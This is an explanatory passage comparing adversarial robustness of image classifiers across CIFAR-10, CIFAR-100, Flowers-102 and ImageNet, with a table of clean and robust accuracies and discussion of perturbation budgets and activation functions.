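The top CIFAR-10 network in the RobustBench ranking has a robust accuracy of 73.71% when each pixel can change by up to 8 grey levels, which is close to the best ImageNet results at 4. If the pictures, classes and training data made no difference, this would suggest that networks for the larger images tolerate only half as much change per pixel.

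*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* gives a fairer comparison, with the same budget of 8 levels throughout. The base-size ConvNeXt was trained on ImageNet, then given further adversarial training on each of the other collections.

| Collection | Image side | Classes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Correctly classified images fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 10 | 93.6% | 58.2% | 38% |
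| CIFAR-100 | 32 | 100 | 74.8% | 34.2% | 54% |
| Flowers-102 | 224 | 102 | 84.0% | 54.8% | 35% |
| ImageNet | 224 | 1,000 | 71.7% | 33.2% | 54% |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same image size, but their robust accuracies differ by 24 percentage points. The network for Flowers-102, a collection of flower photographs, was slightly harder to fool than the one for CIFAR-10, although Flowers-102 images have 49 times as many values. These four collections show that the choice of pictures and classes can matter far more than the size difference between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Image size may still have an effect, since easier classes could hide it.

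A method that improves robustness on one dataset can also reduce it on the other. Xie and colleagues' most robust ResNet-50 on ImageNet used SiLU, but on CIFAR-10 an 18-layer network was less robust with SiLU than with ReLU, and its training error was 4.1 percentage points higher. They note that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 is very sensitive to its settings, and they did not look for better ones.

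The budgets also affect people differently. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), which introduced the top CIFAR-10 network, treats some images attacked at 8 levels as invalid because they mislead people as well. It also cites evidence that attacks on robust networks produce images that fool people more easily. The best achievable score on CIFAR-10 at 8 levels is therefore below 100%, and it may differ from the best achievable score on ImageNet at 4 levels.
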